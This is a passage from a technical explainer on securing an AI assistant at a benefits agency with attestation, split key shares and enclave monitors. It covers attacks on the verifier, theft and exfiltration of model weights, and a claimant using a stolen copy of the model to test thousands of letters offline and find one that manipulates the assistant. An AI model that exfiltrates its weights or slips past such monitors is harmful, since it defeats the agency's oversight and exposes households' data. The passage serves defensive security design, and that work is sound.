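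In NVIDIA's arrangement, the authority that holds the reference values and releases the keys has no administrative access by default to the servers that run the model. Because of this separation, an attacker who steals a password from the cloud company doesn't also get the keys. The separation doesn't protect against an attack on the authority itself.

The agency could run the verifier in an enclave, which would make its signing key harder to steal. But someone would then have to check that enclave, and an attacker who controlled the verifier's list of reference values could still get the doctored loader approved.

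A better defence is to require agreement between separate services. The agency could divide the database password into three shares, one per service, so that any two shares can reconstruct it but one share alone reveals nothing about it. If each service had a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and the three were independent, the chance that an attacker controlled at least two would be about 0.7%. The real chance would be higher if all three ran the same software or had the same administrator. Each service would also have to check the quote against its own copy of the reference values, because if they shared one list, all three would accept a false entry in it.

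If an attacker takes over one of these services, the agency has to correct the list and also replace every password and key the service could have released. It also has to make the case database reject results signed with the verifier's old key. The attacker will still have any case files they already copied.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run them on any computer powerful enough. Nobody expects an attestation quote from a private machine, so the lack of one raises no suspicion. The signal can't restrict the stolen copy or reveal that it exists, and revoking the model's hash affects only relying parties that check it.

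The hardware helps earlier, by making the weights difficult to steal. With key release, a group that hijacked the host would find only an encrypted file. But the owner may have unencrypted copies in backups and on the servers used for training and testing, and a thief would probably look there first.

A bug in the program that runs the model could also let an attacker read the weights from inside the enclave and send them out. Limiting outgoing traffic makes this much slower. Sending 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 28 hours at one megabyte a second, and nearly four months at 10 kilobytes a second. The lower rate is still far more than an assistant needs to send text to a caseworker. A program outside the attacker's reach, such as a monitor in its own enclave, would have to enforce the limit. The model's owner could then check a quote to confirm that the limit was in place, and might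 notice the theft in the monitor's log while it was still going on.

The benefits agency has less to lose, because its model is public and a copy doesn't give access to the case files. But with the same weights and a good guess at the system prompt, a claimant could test thousands of letters at home and send the one that worked most often. The agency would log only that letter.

That would change if the agency trained an adapter for the assistant on its case files. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so someone who stole the adapter might learn details about real households without access to the database. Version 7 of the manifest allows no adapters. If a later version allows one, the agency should encrypt it and release its key only to an attested server, as it does with the database password.
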